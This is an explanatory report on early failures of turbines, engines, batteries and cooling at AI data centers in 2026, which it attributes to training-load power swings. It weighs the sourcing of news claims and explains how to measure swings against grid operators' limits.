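# Early Failure of Batteries, Generators, Turbines and Cooling at AI Data Centers in 2026

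## How an AI data center is powered and cooled

In *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, Malik (2026) reported for Bloomberg in August that rapid swings in AI data centers' electricity demand were making batteries, generators and cooling systems malfunction or wear out far sooner than expected. Even a few minutes of downtime cuts a developer's revenue, and the same swings can destabilize the public grid.

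A data center is a warehouse-like building full of computers in tall metal cabinets, called racks, along with the machinery that powers and cools them. Engineers measure its size in megawatts (MW), the unit for the rate at which it uses electricity. Megawatt-hours (MWh) measure the amount of energy used, so a 100 MW site uses 100 MWh in an hour. A battery is limited both in how fast it can deliver energy and in how much it can store. One that can deliver 100 MW and store 50 MWh can run that site for half an hour. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (Mohammadi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of energy storage, reports that traditional data centers typically drew less than 30 MW. Large AI sites draw hundreds of megawatts, and some reach a gigawatt (1,000 MW).

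### From the grid to the chip

*Large Loads* (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026), an industry report for grid engineers, describes the usual layout. Power arrives from the transmission network, and transformers lower its voltage to between 11 and 15 kilovolts for distribution around the site. Backup generators connect at this level. More transformers then lower the voltage to around 400 volts for the racks (480 volts is typical in the United States). Transformers store almost no energy, so a jump in demand on one side appears immediately on the other.

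Switchgear, the breakers and switches between these stages, connects the power sources and cuts off a faulty section. Next, the uninterruptible power supply, or UPS, converts the incoming alternating current to direct current, keeps a battery charged from it, and converts it back to alternating current for the computers. The UPS is needed because computers tolerate only limited variation in voltage. Most of the equipment follows a tolerance curve from the Information Technology Industry Council, and when the grid voltage goes outside that curve, the site switches to its batteries and then to its generators. In a traditional data center, the battery has to last only until the generators take over.

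Some AI training halls have no UPS. Meier and colleagues consider one unnecessary where a training job regularly saves its state, because the job can restart from the last save, or checkpoint. In an outage, the job then loses the work done since that checkpoint. Anyone examining a site should find out early whether it has a UPS, because without one there is one fewer stage between the chips and the generators.

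Inside the rack, a power supply converts alternating current to direct current, traditionally at 48 volts, and regulators beside each chip reduce that to about one volt. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li et al., 2026) puts energy losses at 2–3% in site distribution, 2–4% in the UPS, 4–6% in the rack power supply and 8–12% in the regulators. Compounded, these losses leave 77–85% of the electricity for the chips.

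Racks also draw much more power than they used to. A rack of ordinary processors peaks at around 30 kilowatts, while NVIDIA's recent Vera Rubin system draws 190 to 230. Designers are preparing for one-megawatt racks, which would need about 20,000 amperes at 48 volts. Song, Kong and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Grid to Chip* that this high current is the main reason the industry is moving toward 800-volt direct current.

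For equipment damage, the important gap in this chain is in handling power swings that last several seconds. According to *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study of a prototype that smooths a rack's power, regulators absorb disturbances shorter than a millisecond and a conventional UPS carries the load through a grid fault. Neither is meant to smooth the slower swings, so they travel up the chain to whatever is generating the power unless somebody adds equipment or software to smooth them.

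### Generators for emergencies and generators for every day

Over 74% of the backup generators that data centers installed in 2024 were diesels, according to a textbook from the University of Texas at Arlington (UTA). A diesel engine burns fuel in cylinders, and the pistons turn a crankshaft that drives the generator. Diesels are useful for backup because they start fast. Data centers typically want backup power within 10 to 30 seconds, and Mission Critical Magazine rates piston engines above turbines for starting speed, and diesel engines above gas engines.

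Backup generators are switched off nearly all the time. *Intro to Data Centers and Air Quality* (Barnes, 2025), a consultant's briefing on permits, describes a typical unit as rated at 2 to 3 MW and tested for about 10 hours a year, mostly in runs of under half an hour. Tennessee SBEAP advises local businesses that American air-quality rules let emergency engines run without limit in an emergency but for no more than 100 hours a year otherwise. VCU News gives a much higher figure for Northern Virginia, about 5% of the time including tests. That would be some 440 hours a year, which is hard to reconcile with the 100-hour limit unless emergencies made up most of it. Designers assume the generators will run a few hours a year, and an engine's hour meter shows whether a particular site has kept to that.

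Gas piston engines also have pistons and a crankshaft but burn natural gas, and their running hours vary far more. *How Operating Hours Define Gas‑Engine Roles in Modern Data Centers*, a guide from the vendor Clarke Energy, covers uses from backup units that run under 100 hours a year to engines that run up to 8,600 of the year's 8,760 hours while a site waits for a grid connection.

A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it, and sends the hot stream through rows of blades on a spinning shaft, which turns the generator. Turbines suit sites that need a lot of power for long periods, and their operators traditionally change output gradually. Jensen and colleagues put the rate at 10 to 20 MW per minute for a turbine that changes output quickly.

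The formal ratings show what a manufacturer has assumed. Matuseski, in *Data Center Continuous (DCC) Ratings*, a paper from the engine maker Cummins, sets out the definitions in the international standard ISO 8528-1:

- A standby rating covers a variable load for at most 200 hours a year.
- A prime rating covers a variable load for unlimited hours, at 70% or less of the generator's rating.
- A continuous rating covers unlimited hours at 100%, and it assumes a constant load.

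An engine that runs around the clock at full output therefore carries a rating based on a constant load. Where these definitions allow a "variable" load, they don't limit how fast it may vary, so a prime rating alone doesn't show that an engine can tolerate a swing every few seconds, and the buyer has to ask the manufacturer.

Engineers could once reasonably assume a steady load. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation's draft *Data Center Load Modeling Technical Reference* (2026) lists pumps, fans, compressors and factory motors as the main large loads of the past, and engineers understood their behavior well. Demand across a whole grid also changed slowly. When a load jumps, a generator first supplies the extra power from the momentum of its spinning shaft, which slows a little until the fuel controls catch up. Many generators share the jump on a public grid, but an islanded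 site runs on its own generators without a grid connection, so those few machines must absorb all of it.

The slowing lowers the frequency of the current. American generators produce current that alternates 60 times a second, or 60 hertz (Hz), and Jensen and colleagues give the acceptable band as 59.9 to 60.1 Hz. Engineers also use hertz to measure swings in demand. Demand that rises and falls once every two seconds swings at 0.5 Hz, and these much slower swings are the ones that matter for most of the damage discussed here.

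### UPS, rack and site batteries

A large AI campus may have batteries in several places. The ratings and timescales below come from Mohammadi and colleagues.

| Battery | Position | Typical power | Usual timescale | Design duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPS battery | Between the switchgear and the racks | Hundreds of kilowatts to megawatts | Responds within 20 milliseconds | Carry the computers until the generators start |
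| Rack battery | Inside or beside a rack | Kilowatts to tens of kilowatts | Milliseconds to seconds | Back up a rack, smooth its power, or both |
| Site battery | At the campus's main electrical connection | Megawatts to hundreds of megawatts | Minutes to hours | Trim peaks in demand, store renewable power, provide backup |

Mohammadi and colleagues estimate that UPS batteries sit idle for more than 99% of their lives, so designers could plan for discharges years apart. A rack battery may also be designed for rare use as backup. Analog Devices' *Smart Battery Backup for Uninterrupted Energy Part 1* describes a common open standard under which each unit delivers 15 kilowatts for four minutes, or one kilowatt-hour, to give the system time to save its data and move the work elsewhere. If an operator uses that unit to smooth training power, it instead goes through shallow charging and discharging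 all day. Other rack batteries, such as the one in the Stanford prototype, are designed for smoothing, so the label "rack battery" is a poor guide to what a unit can endure.

A battery's position also determines what it can protect. A site battery can shield a turbine or the grid from a power swing, but the swing still passes through the UPS and the wiring inside the building. A battery in the rack can stop the swing before it reaches that equipment.

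### From the chip to the outside air

Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. Traditional data centers blow chilled air through the server rooms, which is cheap and reliable but poorly suited to racks above 100 kilowatts. AI sites increasingly cool each processor with a cold plate, a metal block with narrow channels through which coolant flows. The warmed coolant goes to a coolant distribution unit, where pumps keep it moving and a heat exchanger passes its heat to the building's water loop. A chiller, a large refrigeration machine, cools that water, and cooling towers or fans release the heat outdoors.

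The designers of this plant planned for gradual changes, such as a hall filling with servers or a hot afternoon. Song and colleagues warn that cooling loops respond much more slowly than AI workloads fluctuate, and that this delay can impair heat removal, especially when the job-scheduling software runs independently of the cooling controls. The volume of liquid should even out a dip of a second or so before it reaches the chiller, but probably not a pause of several minutes when a job stops and restarts.

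Song and colleagues report that cooling equipment can take 10–20% of a data center's total power. Its pumps and compressors draw on the same building supply as the computers, so a swing in computing power can disturb a pump motor through the voltage, even if the temperature doesn't change. The usual measure of cooling and other overhead is power usage effectiveness, the site's total energy divided by the energy its computers use. Meier and colleagues cite an industry average of 1.56 and a Google average of 1.09, which correspond to 56 MWh and 9 MWh of overhead for every 100 MWh of computing.

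### Why training chips rise and fall together

An ordinary cloud data center runs millions of small, unrelated jobs. One server finishes a search while another starts processing a payment, and scheduling software staggers the starts over several seconds. As a result, total power demand changes gradually, over minutes or hours.

Training a large AI model is a single job spread over thousands of chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a study by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, describes how the GPUs work in a repeating cycle. Each GPU processes its own share of the training data and calculates how the model's internal numbers should change. The GPUs then combine their results so that every copy of the model receives the same update, and none can start the next round until all have finished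 this exchange. A GPU draws close to its maximum power during the calculation, but its power can fall almost to idle during the exchange or while the system writes a checkpoint. The cycle may repeat about once a second or only once in tens of seconds, depending on the job.

If the power draw of 10,000 chips varies in lockstep, the total fluctuates 10,000 times as much as that of a single chip. If the chips vary randomly and independently, most of the ups and downs cancel, and the typical fluctuation of the total grows only with the square root of their number, to 100 times that of a single chip. Jensen and colleagues give the example of a 50,000-GPU job that might draw 35 MW while calculating and 7 MW while communicating. The chips make that 28 MW change in milliseconds, but a turbine that ramps at 10 to 20 MW per minute would need roughly one and a half to three minutes to follow it.

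Programmers can shorten the idle gaps by overlapping some of the communication with calculation, but Choukse and colleagues find that most such jobs still have a substantial pause at the end of each round. Training methods that let the chips run out of sync tend to reduce accuracy or take longer to reach a good result.

The power demand of inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, follows the public's daily habits, with irregular bursts on top. Among reviewers, Mohammadi and colleagues call this demand comparatively smooth, while Song and colleagues cite work that found it highly volatile. Because inference is not synchronized across chips the way training is, a site's mix of the two is one of the first things to establish when equipment there has broken.

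### Fatigue, wear, malfunction and failure

Modest load swings can damage metal through fatigue, in which repeated stress makes cracks grow even when each stress is too small to break the part. A training job that swings once every two seconds produces 43,200 swings a day and nearly 16 million a year, whereas a backup diesel generator with a weekly test starts about 50 times a year. Whether all those swings do harm depends on how much stress each one puts on the part. Power Magazine, a trade publication, attributes frequent fatigue in turbines at islanded sites to load swings. Choukse and colleagues warn that swings matching a natural frequency of the turbine shaft can build up large twisting vibrations, which can eventually break the shaft.

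People in the industry often use "wear", "malfunction" and "failure" loosely, but each term requires different evidence. Wear is the gradual loss of material or capacity that occurs in any equipment with use. A malfunction is incorrect behavior in equipment that may be physically sound. For example, a UPS might switch to its battery when grid power is normal, and changing its settings may fix the problem. A failure leaves equipment unable to do its job until someone repairs or replaces it. A failure is premature if it happens well before the end of the equipment's design life or warranty. A battery with a ten-year warranty that needs replacing after eight months has failed prematurely, even if the cause is ordinary wear that happened unusually fast.

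## What was reported to have failed, and on whose word

Most of the public evidence that power swings are already breaking equipment comes from one article, which Malik published on August 6, 2026. Malik interviewed more than three dozen people in the US and Europe, including power suppliers, data-center developers, grid operators, investors, insurers and regulators. Almost all said the physical stresses on the facilities were evident. But far fewer described something that had broken, and a machine can run under obvious stress for years without failing. Malik names one person and one organization as sources for actual damage, and the other sources for it are anonymous.

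| Equipment and damage | Place | Source | Source's commercial interest | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gas piston engines: cranks broke off | No site named | Several unnamed interviewees | Unknown | Number, make, running hours, exact part |
| Gas turbines: cracks | xAI's Colossus, Memphis | One unnamed interviewee | Unknown | Number, model, cracked part, date |
| Gas turbines: cracks | "Much smaller" UK data centers | Andrew Cunningham, head of GeoPura | GeoPura supplies hydrogen for fuel cells that smooth power | Sites, owners, models, how Cunningham knows |
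| Power-smoothing batteries: replacement within months or weeks | No site named | Uptime Institute and other people who work with operators | Uptime sells advice on reliability; the others' interests are unknown | Number, type, position, cycling history |
| Cooling systems: malfunction or early wear | None | None given | Not applicable | Any described case |

### Broken engines and cracked turbines

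Several people told Malik that cranks on small natural gas engines had broken off, which is the most severe damage reported. They presumably meant the crankshaft or one of its offset arms, and losing either stops an engine. It isn't clear whether these engines ran around the clock or stood by as backup. Their running hours would help a great deal in explaining the breakages, because a nearly new engine can also break from a faulty part or poor installation.

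Malik cites a single unnamed person who said that gas-fired turbines at Colossus, xAI's computing site in Memphis, had developed cracks. The same person said that the site had batteries to smooth the swings and reduce the strain on the turbines. SpaceX, xAI's parent company, did not respond to Malik's request for comment. SpaceX acquired xAI on February 2, 2026, according to its share-offering prospectus, the *S-1/A*.

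Other accounts support what Malik's source said about batteries. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter that covers the chip industry, reports that Tesla's Megapack, a large battery system, was chosen for Colossus. According to next BIG future, generators charge the Megapacks, which then discharge to power the training jobs. Malik's source got this detail right, but it was already public, so it makes the claim about cracks only slightly more credible.

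Malik doesn't say whether the turbines cracked before or after xAI added batteries. If they cracked before, xAI may have added the batteries because it blamed the load swings for the cracks. If the batteries were already working, either they didn't smooth the load enough or something else cracked the turbines.

No one outside the company can calculate a failure rate from the claim either, because even the number of turbines is uncertain. BigDATAwire (2025) cited early reports of 14 turbines of 2.5 MW each, while residents' observations suggested there might be more than 35. If, hypothetically, three turbines had cracked, that would be 21% of 14 but under 9% of 35. The models are also unclear. Thirty-five 2.5 MW turbines would supply about 88 MW, but SemiAnalysis puts the turbines from one rental company, Solaris, at about 240 MW on the Memphis site, so larger turbines probably ran there too,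 at least at some stage. BigDATAwire also reported that xAI planned to remove half its temporary generators by the end of summer 2025, so the cracked turbines may have left the site long ago.

Cunningham, GeoPura's chief executive, told Malik that turbines had also cracked at much smaller data centers in the UK. If so, the problem isn't confined to giant campuses, and it matters to anyone running a modest site. Cunningham is named, and so has a reputation to lose if the claim is false. GeoPura supplies hydrogen for fuel cells that smooth power at some sites, so Cunningham may well have heard about the cracks from customers. But the company also gains if operators come to distrust turbines under fluctuating loads. Malik doesn't report whether Cunningham saw the damage, read an inspection report or heard about it in conversation.

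Malik also quotes Jennifer Scanlon, the head of the testing and certification company UL Solutions, on the danger of arc flashes, in which current jumps between conductors. Scanlon said cracks or wear could cause them and that they might damage AI chips. Malik doesn't describe a data center where this happened.

### Short-lived batteries and the missing cooling case

According to the Uptime Institute and others who work with operators, batteries installed to smooth power have sometimes needed replacement within months or even weeks because of the high strain. The claim isn't a forecast for the battery in a conventional UPS, unless that battery also smooths power.

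It is unclear from the claim where in the building the batteries were. This matters because a technician can swap a rack battery in minutes, but replacing a site battery after a few weeks would be a serious loss. The reason for replacing them is also unclear. They may have stopped working, lost too much capacity or been the wrong kind for the job. Malik doesn't report that any caught fire.

Amber Villegas-Williamson, a principal consultant at Uptime, said that "this problem" occurs at data centers in the Middle East, Africa, Europe and the US. She was probably referring to early battery replacement, which the article discusses immediately before her remark. But she may have meant the complaint just before that, from several interviewees, that developers in a hurry install too little smoothing equipment.

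The claim about cooling failures has the weakest support. Malik's opening sentence lists cooling systems among the equipment that malfunctions or wears out early, but Malik gives no example. The closest is a remark by Jason Hoffman, chief strategy officer of the data-center company Switch, who mentioned a pump as something that might break while explaining that idle computers cost more than the broken part.

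Ten days earlier, Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) said that a campus in Abilene, Texas, part of OpenAI's Stargate project, had reportedly gone offline for days at a time because of trouble with power and cooling equipment. It also described a small off-grid site in Virginia that lost its gas turbines for 24 hours and ran on diesel generators. Axios didn't blame power swings for either outage, so anyone who cites Abilene as the missing cooling case is combining two separate reports and assuming the cause.

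### What it would take to check the claims

An engineer investigating one of these failures would ask for information that Malik's article doesn't contain:

- **How many units failed, and how many similar units didn't.** Without the second number, a cluster of failures may be ordinary bad luck in a large fleet.
- **The make, the model and the part.** "Turbine" could mean a blade, a casing or the main shaft, and heat alone can crack some of these.
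- **Running hours, number of starts and date of installation.** These show whether the failure was premature by the manufacturer's own standard.
- **A recording of the power swings at the machine.** A monthly energy bill or a one-minute average would hide them.
- **A laboratory examination of the broken surface.** It can often distinguish a crack that grew gradually from a sudden overload or a defect in the casting.

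For a battery, the equivalent records are its chemistry and rating, how deeply and how often it discharged, and how much capacity it had left when the operator removed it. The warranty also matters because some warranties limit the total energy that may pass through the battery.

Much of this information probably exists in maintenance logs, control systems and insurers' files. Owners have reasons to keep it private, such as a warranty dispute or a nervous lender. There are also so few sites that an engineer who gave the turbine model and the month of failure would effectively identify the site. Axios cites a count by the research firm Cleanview of 59 data centers that plan to generate their own power, with a combined capacity of about 90 gigawatts. Occam Edge, which analyzes infrastructure risk, tracks only 12 projects where on-site power is the primary supply.

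### How far to trust the interviewees

At least four of the eleven people Malik names work for companies that sell or are developing equipment to steady power: Cunningham at GeoPura, Drew Baglino at Heron Power Electronics, Jon Parrella at the storage developer Terraflow Energy and Sreemant Roy at Schneider Electric. Such companies benefit from the belief that power swings destroy machinery. Companies that sell smoothing equipment also benefit from the complaint that new sites lack it, though Malik attributes that complaint to several unnamed people.

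Suppliers have an interest in what they report, but they are likely to hear about failures before almost anyone else, because an operator with a cracked turbine calls the people who might fix it. They also know what the equipment can normally withstand. It is reasonable to believe a supplier's report that a customer's turbine cracked, and to be more careful about the supplier's explanation of why.

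Several of the other groups Malik interviewed stand to lose from this story, including insurers, who pay for broken machines, and investors in the sites. Chris James, chief executive of the developer Joulent, told Malik that power delivery at a planned 2.67-gigawatt campus in West Texas would start in 2028 instead of 2027 to allow more time for engineering. A developer has little reason to invent a year's delay. But the campus has no running equipment yet, so the delay is evidence that developers take the problem seriously, but not evidence of damage. A person involved in financing data centers said some sites have uptime near 80%, but didn't connect that figure to any particular broken machine.

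Agreement among three dozen people is good evidence that the industry is worried, but much weaker evidence of how often machines fail, because several of them may be describing the same incident. Five people could have heard about one broken crankshaft from the same contractor. Malik doesn't report how many of the interviewees examined damage themselves, or how many separate incidents they had in mind.

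It seems likely that some equipment has failed early at some AI data centers and that people close to those sites blame the swings. The battery claim is the most credible, because an organization that works with many operators made it on the record and because heavy cycling is an obvious way to wear out a battery. The engine claim is the next most credible, with several sources, all unnamed. Each turbine claim depends on one person. None of the claims includes a probability of failure, but they justify an inspection at any site where engines or turbines carry a training load with little smoothing.

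### Errors in the retellings

Many people will have read these claims in a reprint or summary, and some of the changes would matter to an engineer. For example, The Star's *AI’s volatile power demand is damaging its own data centres* has "cracks" where the original has "cranks", so in that version cracks on small gas engines "have broken off". A reader will probably conclude that the engines had cracked, which is milder than what Malik's sources described. The reprint in Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication, has the correct word.

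Business Report's *How millisecond demand swings are quietly destroying data center hardware* reports cracks in both generators and turbines, but Malik mentions them only in turbines. It also lists transformers as strained equipment, whereas Malik includes them among the devices that can help stabilize power. Its summary of the battery claim omits that the batteries were used for smoothing, which could lead a facilities manager to check the wrong ones.

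Other retellings make the claims sound more certain. *AI Boom Exposes Data Center Weakness*, from a Ukrainian website, presents the cracks at Colossus as a finding and doesn't mention that the description came from one anonymous person. In *AI数据中心用电新难题*, an article for Chinese investors, 董 writes that the operator installed batteries after the turbines cracked, but Malik never gives that order of events. 董 also describes Cunningham as "confirming" the UK cases, although Cunningham was the only source for them.

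OECD's database entry *AI-Induced Power Fluctuations Damage Data Center Infrastructure* can also look like independent confirmation. It classifies the story as an incident in which harm has already occurred, but contains no evidence beyond the news coverage. The text is labeled "AI generated" and carries a notice that it doesn't represent the OECD's official views. Counting the OECD entry, the reprints and the original as separate sources would mean counting the same interviews several times.

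Volkov (2026), in *GE Vernova Books 7 Turbine Orders for Every 1 It Ships*, misinterprets a study from Pennsylvania State University. Researchers there modeled how AI loads could cause fatigue in turbine shafts and proposed limits on load swings. Volkov infers from these limits that unrestricted operation "IS causing damage" today, but engineers also set limits to prevent damage that hasn't started. Volkov later acknowledges that nobody has measured the actual damage across working turbines.

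### Replies and later reports

By early December 2026, xAI appeared to have made no public reply about the cracks. The closest thing to a statement from the turbine side came on the same day as Malik's article, when Solaris' co-chief executive Bill Zartler told investors that the company was supplying two data centers and "consistently achieving high reliability" (Solaris, *Q2 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). Zartler didn't name the sites in that remark or mention cracks. His remark is compatible with Malik's account, because a power plant with spare turbines can deliver reliable electricity while one is away for repair. Solaris rents out turbines, so it had as much reason to reassure investors as GeoPura has to worry operators.

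In July, Solaris expanded an agreement for a 660 MW plant to include batteries, and it has added energy storage to another large contract. In November, *Spiky AI Loads Are Forcing a Rethink of Data Center Power* (Larson, 2026) presented the case for batteries and grid-forming inverters, which are electronics that can set a stable voltage and frequency themselves, as made by Brad Witter of Generac, a company best known for its generators. Companies that made their money from engines and turbines now want batteries alongside that equipment. Equipment failures may be one reason, but customers also buy batteries to cover outages and meet grid rules.

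After Malik's article first appeared, James added a statement that developers can't design a data center and its power supply independently. The version Carrier Management printed a week later includes that statement but no longer mentions Microsoft or its requirement for 99.999% reliability, which were both in the original passage about the West Texas campus. The equipment claims are the same in both versions.

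Nilanjan Ray Chaudhuri, one of the Penn State researchers, told Investor's Business Daily that he had heard of generator shafts snapping because of these fluctuations, including one on a machine of at least 50 MW, according to excerpts in skybrian-links' *AI data center turbines, backlogged for years, are suffering early deaths*. That machine would be about twenty times as large as the turbines in the early reports from Memphis, so he probably wasn't repeating the Colossus story. His account is hearsay, with no site or date, and Tesla, which sells Megapacks for smoothing, helped pay for the Penn State study. Investor's Business Daily noted that data on the extent of the turbine problem are scarce because operators are secretive and the problem is new.

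## Measuring power swings and comparing them with grid limits

Malik's sources gave no recording of the power at any machine that broke. A site's operator can record it with the kind of recorder that grid engineers already use to study faults, and compare the recording with the limits that several grid operators have begun to publish. Those limits are meant to protect generators on the public grid, but they are also a useful reference for an islanded site, where the owner has to set the limits.

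### Recording fast enough

If a load jumps between 20 and 100 MW every second, a meter that reports once a minute shows a steady 60 MW.

A recorder needs more than two samples per cycle to capture a swing. Grid operators monitor their networks with phasor measurement units, which commonly report 30 times a second and so can't capture swings faster than 15 Hz. Some swings are faster. *Large Electronic Load Sub-Synchronous Oscillation (LEL-SSO) Power Variation Challenges and Discussion* (Zhang and Rose, 2026) lists a 23 Hz event in Texas in 2024 and two events on Dominion Energy's network, one at about 14.7 Hz and one between 1 and 11 Hz. Zhang and Rose are engineers at the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid. Yazdanpanah (2025) presented fault-recorder data showing that the Texas swing was about 50 MW from peak to trough. It came from a large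 electronic load, which wasn't necessarily training AI.

At 30 samples a second, a meter would either filter out a 23 Hz swing or record it as a false swing at 7 Hz. Zhang and Rose (2026) warn in *Large Computational Load (LCL) Power Variation Limit and Monitoring Requirement* that operators may need a higher sampling rate.

Averaging inside the meter causes a similar error. Many meters calculate power over one full cycle of the supply, a sixtieth of a second. This removes about 22% of a 23 Hz swing and 91% of a 55 Hz swing, so the chart understates both. It is safer to record the voltage and current waveforms on all three phases, multiply voltage by current at each instant, and add the results across the phases. With a steady, balanced load this total is constant, so any variation in it comes from the load.

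Sampling 1,000 times a second is comfortably fast enough to measure swings up to 55 Hz. Six channels at that rate, with two bytes per sample, produce about 1 GB of data a day, so an operator can easily record for several weeks. A recording of a few hours would probably miss rarer events, such as a job failure.

Many fault recorders save high-speed data only when the voltage dips or a breaker opens. A training job's power draw can swing all day without causing either, and Zhang and Rose note that such recorders may need extra triggers. One sensible trigger is a change in power of more than 10 MW within five seconds, which matches ERCOT's proposed limit.

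### Where to put the meters

Draft American standards would put the recorder on the high-voltage side of the main transformer or at the common point of connection, according to Meier (2026), in *NERC Computational Load Update*. A recorder there captures what the grid receives. Someone investigating damage inside the site also needs recordings from:

- **The terminals of each generator.** Machines don't always share a swing equally, so the plant's total can hide one that is working much harder than its neighbors.
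- **Both sides of any UPS or smoothing battery.** The difference between the two recordings is what the battery absorbed, which also shows how hard it is cycling.
- **The feed to at least one training hall.** This gives the swing before any site equipment has reduced it.

The recorders need synchronized clocks to show which changes happen at the same moment. If a hall's demand and the load on its generators drop together, by 80 MW and 75 MW, the battery between them is absorbing little of the swing. The servers' own power readings can't replace the recorders because they are too slow to track a training cycle that repeats every second. Jensen and colleagues point out that rack telemetry can take up to a second to register a ramp.

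### Size, ramp rate and frequency

The simplest measure of a power swing is its size from peak to trough over a stated period. Some limits instead use the amplitude, which is the distance from the midpoint to the peak and is therefore half as large.

Ramp rate is the change in power divided by the time over which it is measured, so a figure means little without that interval. If a load drops by 28 MW in 10 milliseconds, the ramp rate is 2,800 MW per second when measured over those 10 milliseconds, but 28 MW per second when measured over a full second.

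Frequency content shows how the swing divides between slow and fast movements, and so whether any of it falls near a turbine shaft's natural frequencies. Engineers find it with a Fourier transform, which treats a recording as a sum of smooth waves of different frequencies. To find how much of the recording moves at 5 Hz, for example, the software multiplies it, moment by moment, by a pure 5 Hz wave and averages the result. The average is large if the load has a 5 Hz rhythm, because the products reinforce one another; otherwise they mostly cancel. The software uses two such waves, a quarter-cycle apart, so that it detects the rhythm regardless of when it starts. It repeats this for each frequency and lists the megawatts at each one.

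A longer recording can separate frequencies that are closer together. One second of data gives frequencies 1 Hz apart, and ten seconds gives frequencies 0.1 Hz apart. Finding a pattern that repeats every 22 seconds requires at least 22 seconds of data, and preferably several minutes.

Jensen and colleagues reduce a grid's requirements to two conditions. The ramp rate must not exceed a set fraction of the site's rated power per second, and no part of the power swing above a chosen frequency may exceed a set size. If every rack meets both conditions in proportion to its own rating, the whole training cluster meets them too. A buyer can therefore learn a lot by testing one rack before the site is built.

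### Start-up, iterations, checkpoints and job failures

A single training job produces several kinds of swing, and each needs a different measure.

| Event | Change in power | How often | Most useful measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | Rapid rise from idle | Once per start or restart | Upward ramp rate |
| Training iteration | Brief drop and recovery | Every few seconds in many jobs | Frequency content and size |
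| Checkpoint | Drop while the system saves its state | Every few minutes | Size and duration |
| Job failure or stall | Sudden drop toward idle | Unpredictable | Downward ramp rate and size |

On a power chart, a checkpoint can look much like a stall. An operator can tell them apart using the job scheduler's log if its clock matches the power recorder's. Without this check, the operator may spend money smoothing the swings from iterations when restarts are causing the largest ramps.

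*Limiting the Impact of AI Data Centers on Fatigue Life* (Hossain, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) reports that power can rise by up to 70% of the site's power rating in a short time during start-up. Tesla helped to fund this Penn State study.

The fastest power change documented here came from a job failure. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) shows a 40 MW power trace derived from a job on NVIDIA's H100 chips. About 400 seconds in, a fault cut the power at up to 193.7 MW per second, fast enough to remove all 40 MW in about a fifth of a second. According to the paper, a modern 200 MW gas turbine used for load balancing may change its output by only 0.5 MW per second, so it would need 80 seconds to make the same change.

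That ratio of nearly 400 to 1 applies to a turbine in normal operation. When a turbine suddenly loses load, its speed controls can cut the fuel much faster. The trace is also "derived from" an H100 job, which is weaker evidence than a reading from the main meter of a 40 MW site. If the researchers scaled up a smaller recording, they implicitly assumed that all the chips stopped together. In a real failure, some racks might stop a fraction of a second after others, which would lower the peak rate considerably.

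A second trace from the same group has a much slower rhythm. The group tested its EasyRider prototype with a pattern based on one that Choukse and colleagues had published, in which the largest dips come about every 22 seconds. The Fourier transform has a prominent peak near 0.045 Hz. Jensen and colleagues expressed the power as a fraction of the maximum, so the trace is good evidence of the rhythm and shape of a training load but doesn't give any site's power in megawatts.

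### Newer chips and inference

Power traces from H100s may not represent newer hardware well. Jensen and colleagues put the power drop at 80–95% for large clusters of modern accelerators, compared with about 80% for an H100. But NVIDIA's newer GB300 system has features to reduce swings: capacitors in its power shelves, a cap on power at start-up and support for a more gradual shutdown. The capacitors cover changes of up to about 60 milliseconds, so they can smooth the start of a drop but can't keep power steady through a one-second pause.

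A job that draws 12.5 MW produces a 10 MW swing when its power falls by 80%. Many training jobs are far larger than that, so a big site could still have swings above 10 MW even if the chips improved substantially. Buyers should ask the supplier for a recording of the exact rack's power draw during a real training job, with the smoothing features set as they will be in service.

Reviewers disagree about how much power draw swings during inference, but the square-root rule for independent chips gives a rough scale. If 100,000 chips each varied by about half a kilowatt while serving unrelated requests, their total draw would typically vary by only about 0.16 MW, compared with 50 MW if they all varied in lockstep. If the chips varied together in groups of 72, as they might when one rack runs one large model, the total would typically vary by about 1.3 MW, with occasional peaks a few times higher.

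Unrelated requests are therefore unlikely to swing a site's power by 10 MW within seconds, but a single event that affects many servers at once could, such as a software restart across a hall or a sudden transfer of traffic from another site. An operator can check by recording a hall's power for a week or two while it runs only inference, including during at least one software update.

### Can a 1 GW site draw 1.5 GW?

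According to one claim, an AI campus rated at 1 GW may briefly draw 1.5 GW. Whether this would cause harm depends on which parts of the power supply system carry the extra power and for how long.

An extra 500 MW for one millisecond is 0.14 kilowatt-hours across the whole campus. Components beside the chips can supply that with almost no effect on the generators. Over 60 milliseconds, the extra energy is about 8 kilowatt-hours, which capacitors in the racks can still supply. Over five seconds, it is nearly 700 kilowatt-hours, which has to come from batteries, generators or the grid. A brief 50% overshoot at the chips can therefore cause almost no overshoot at the main meter.

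The two numbers may also measure different things:

- **Computers and the whole site.** At the industry-average power usage effectiveness of 1.56, computers that use 1 GW need a supply of 1.56 GW all the time. This isn't an overshoot.
- **Average and peak.** A load that spends 58% of its time at 1.5 GW and the rest at 0.3 GW averages about 1 GW. The peak is real, but it is the normal top of the swing.
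- **Rated maximum and actual draw.** Only here does the site exceed what its owner told the grid to expect.

In the H100 examples, the large power swings are drops from full power toward idle. A brief overshoot at the chips is plausible, but a 50% excess at the main connection for several seconds is doubtful without a recording from that point. An engineer should ask for the highest average power at the main connection over one supply cycle, over one second and over one minute. If the excess appears only in the one-cycle average, it is mostly a problem for the electrical equipment near the chips.

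### Limits proposed or issued by grid operators

The five limits below use different measures, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. Hossain and colleagues summarize all five as they stood in May 2026. The last column applies them to a 100 MW site whose load jumps between 20 and 100 MW once a second.

| Grid organization | Limit on power swings | Latest known status | Result for the example |
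|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT (Texas) | 10 MW peak to peak in any rolling 5 seconds, counting movements from 0.1 to 55 Hz | Proposed; still a proposal in October 2026 | Fails: 80 MW |
| PSEG Long Island | 3.5 MW for any two neighboring 1 Hz steps from 5 to 55 Hz, using amplitudes averaged over 10 seconds | Issued in February 2026 | Fails: 10.2 MW |
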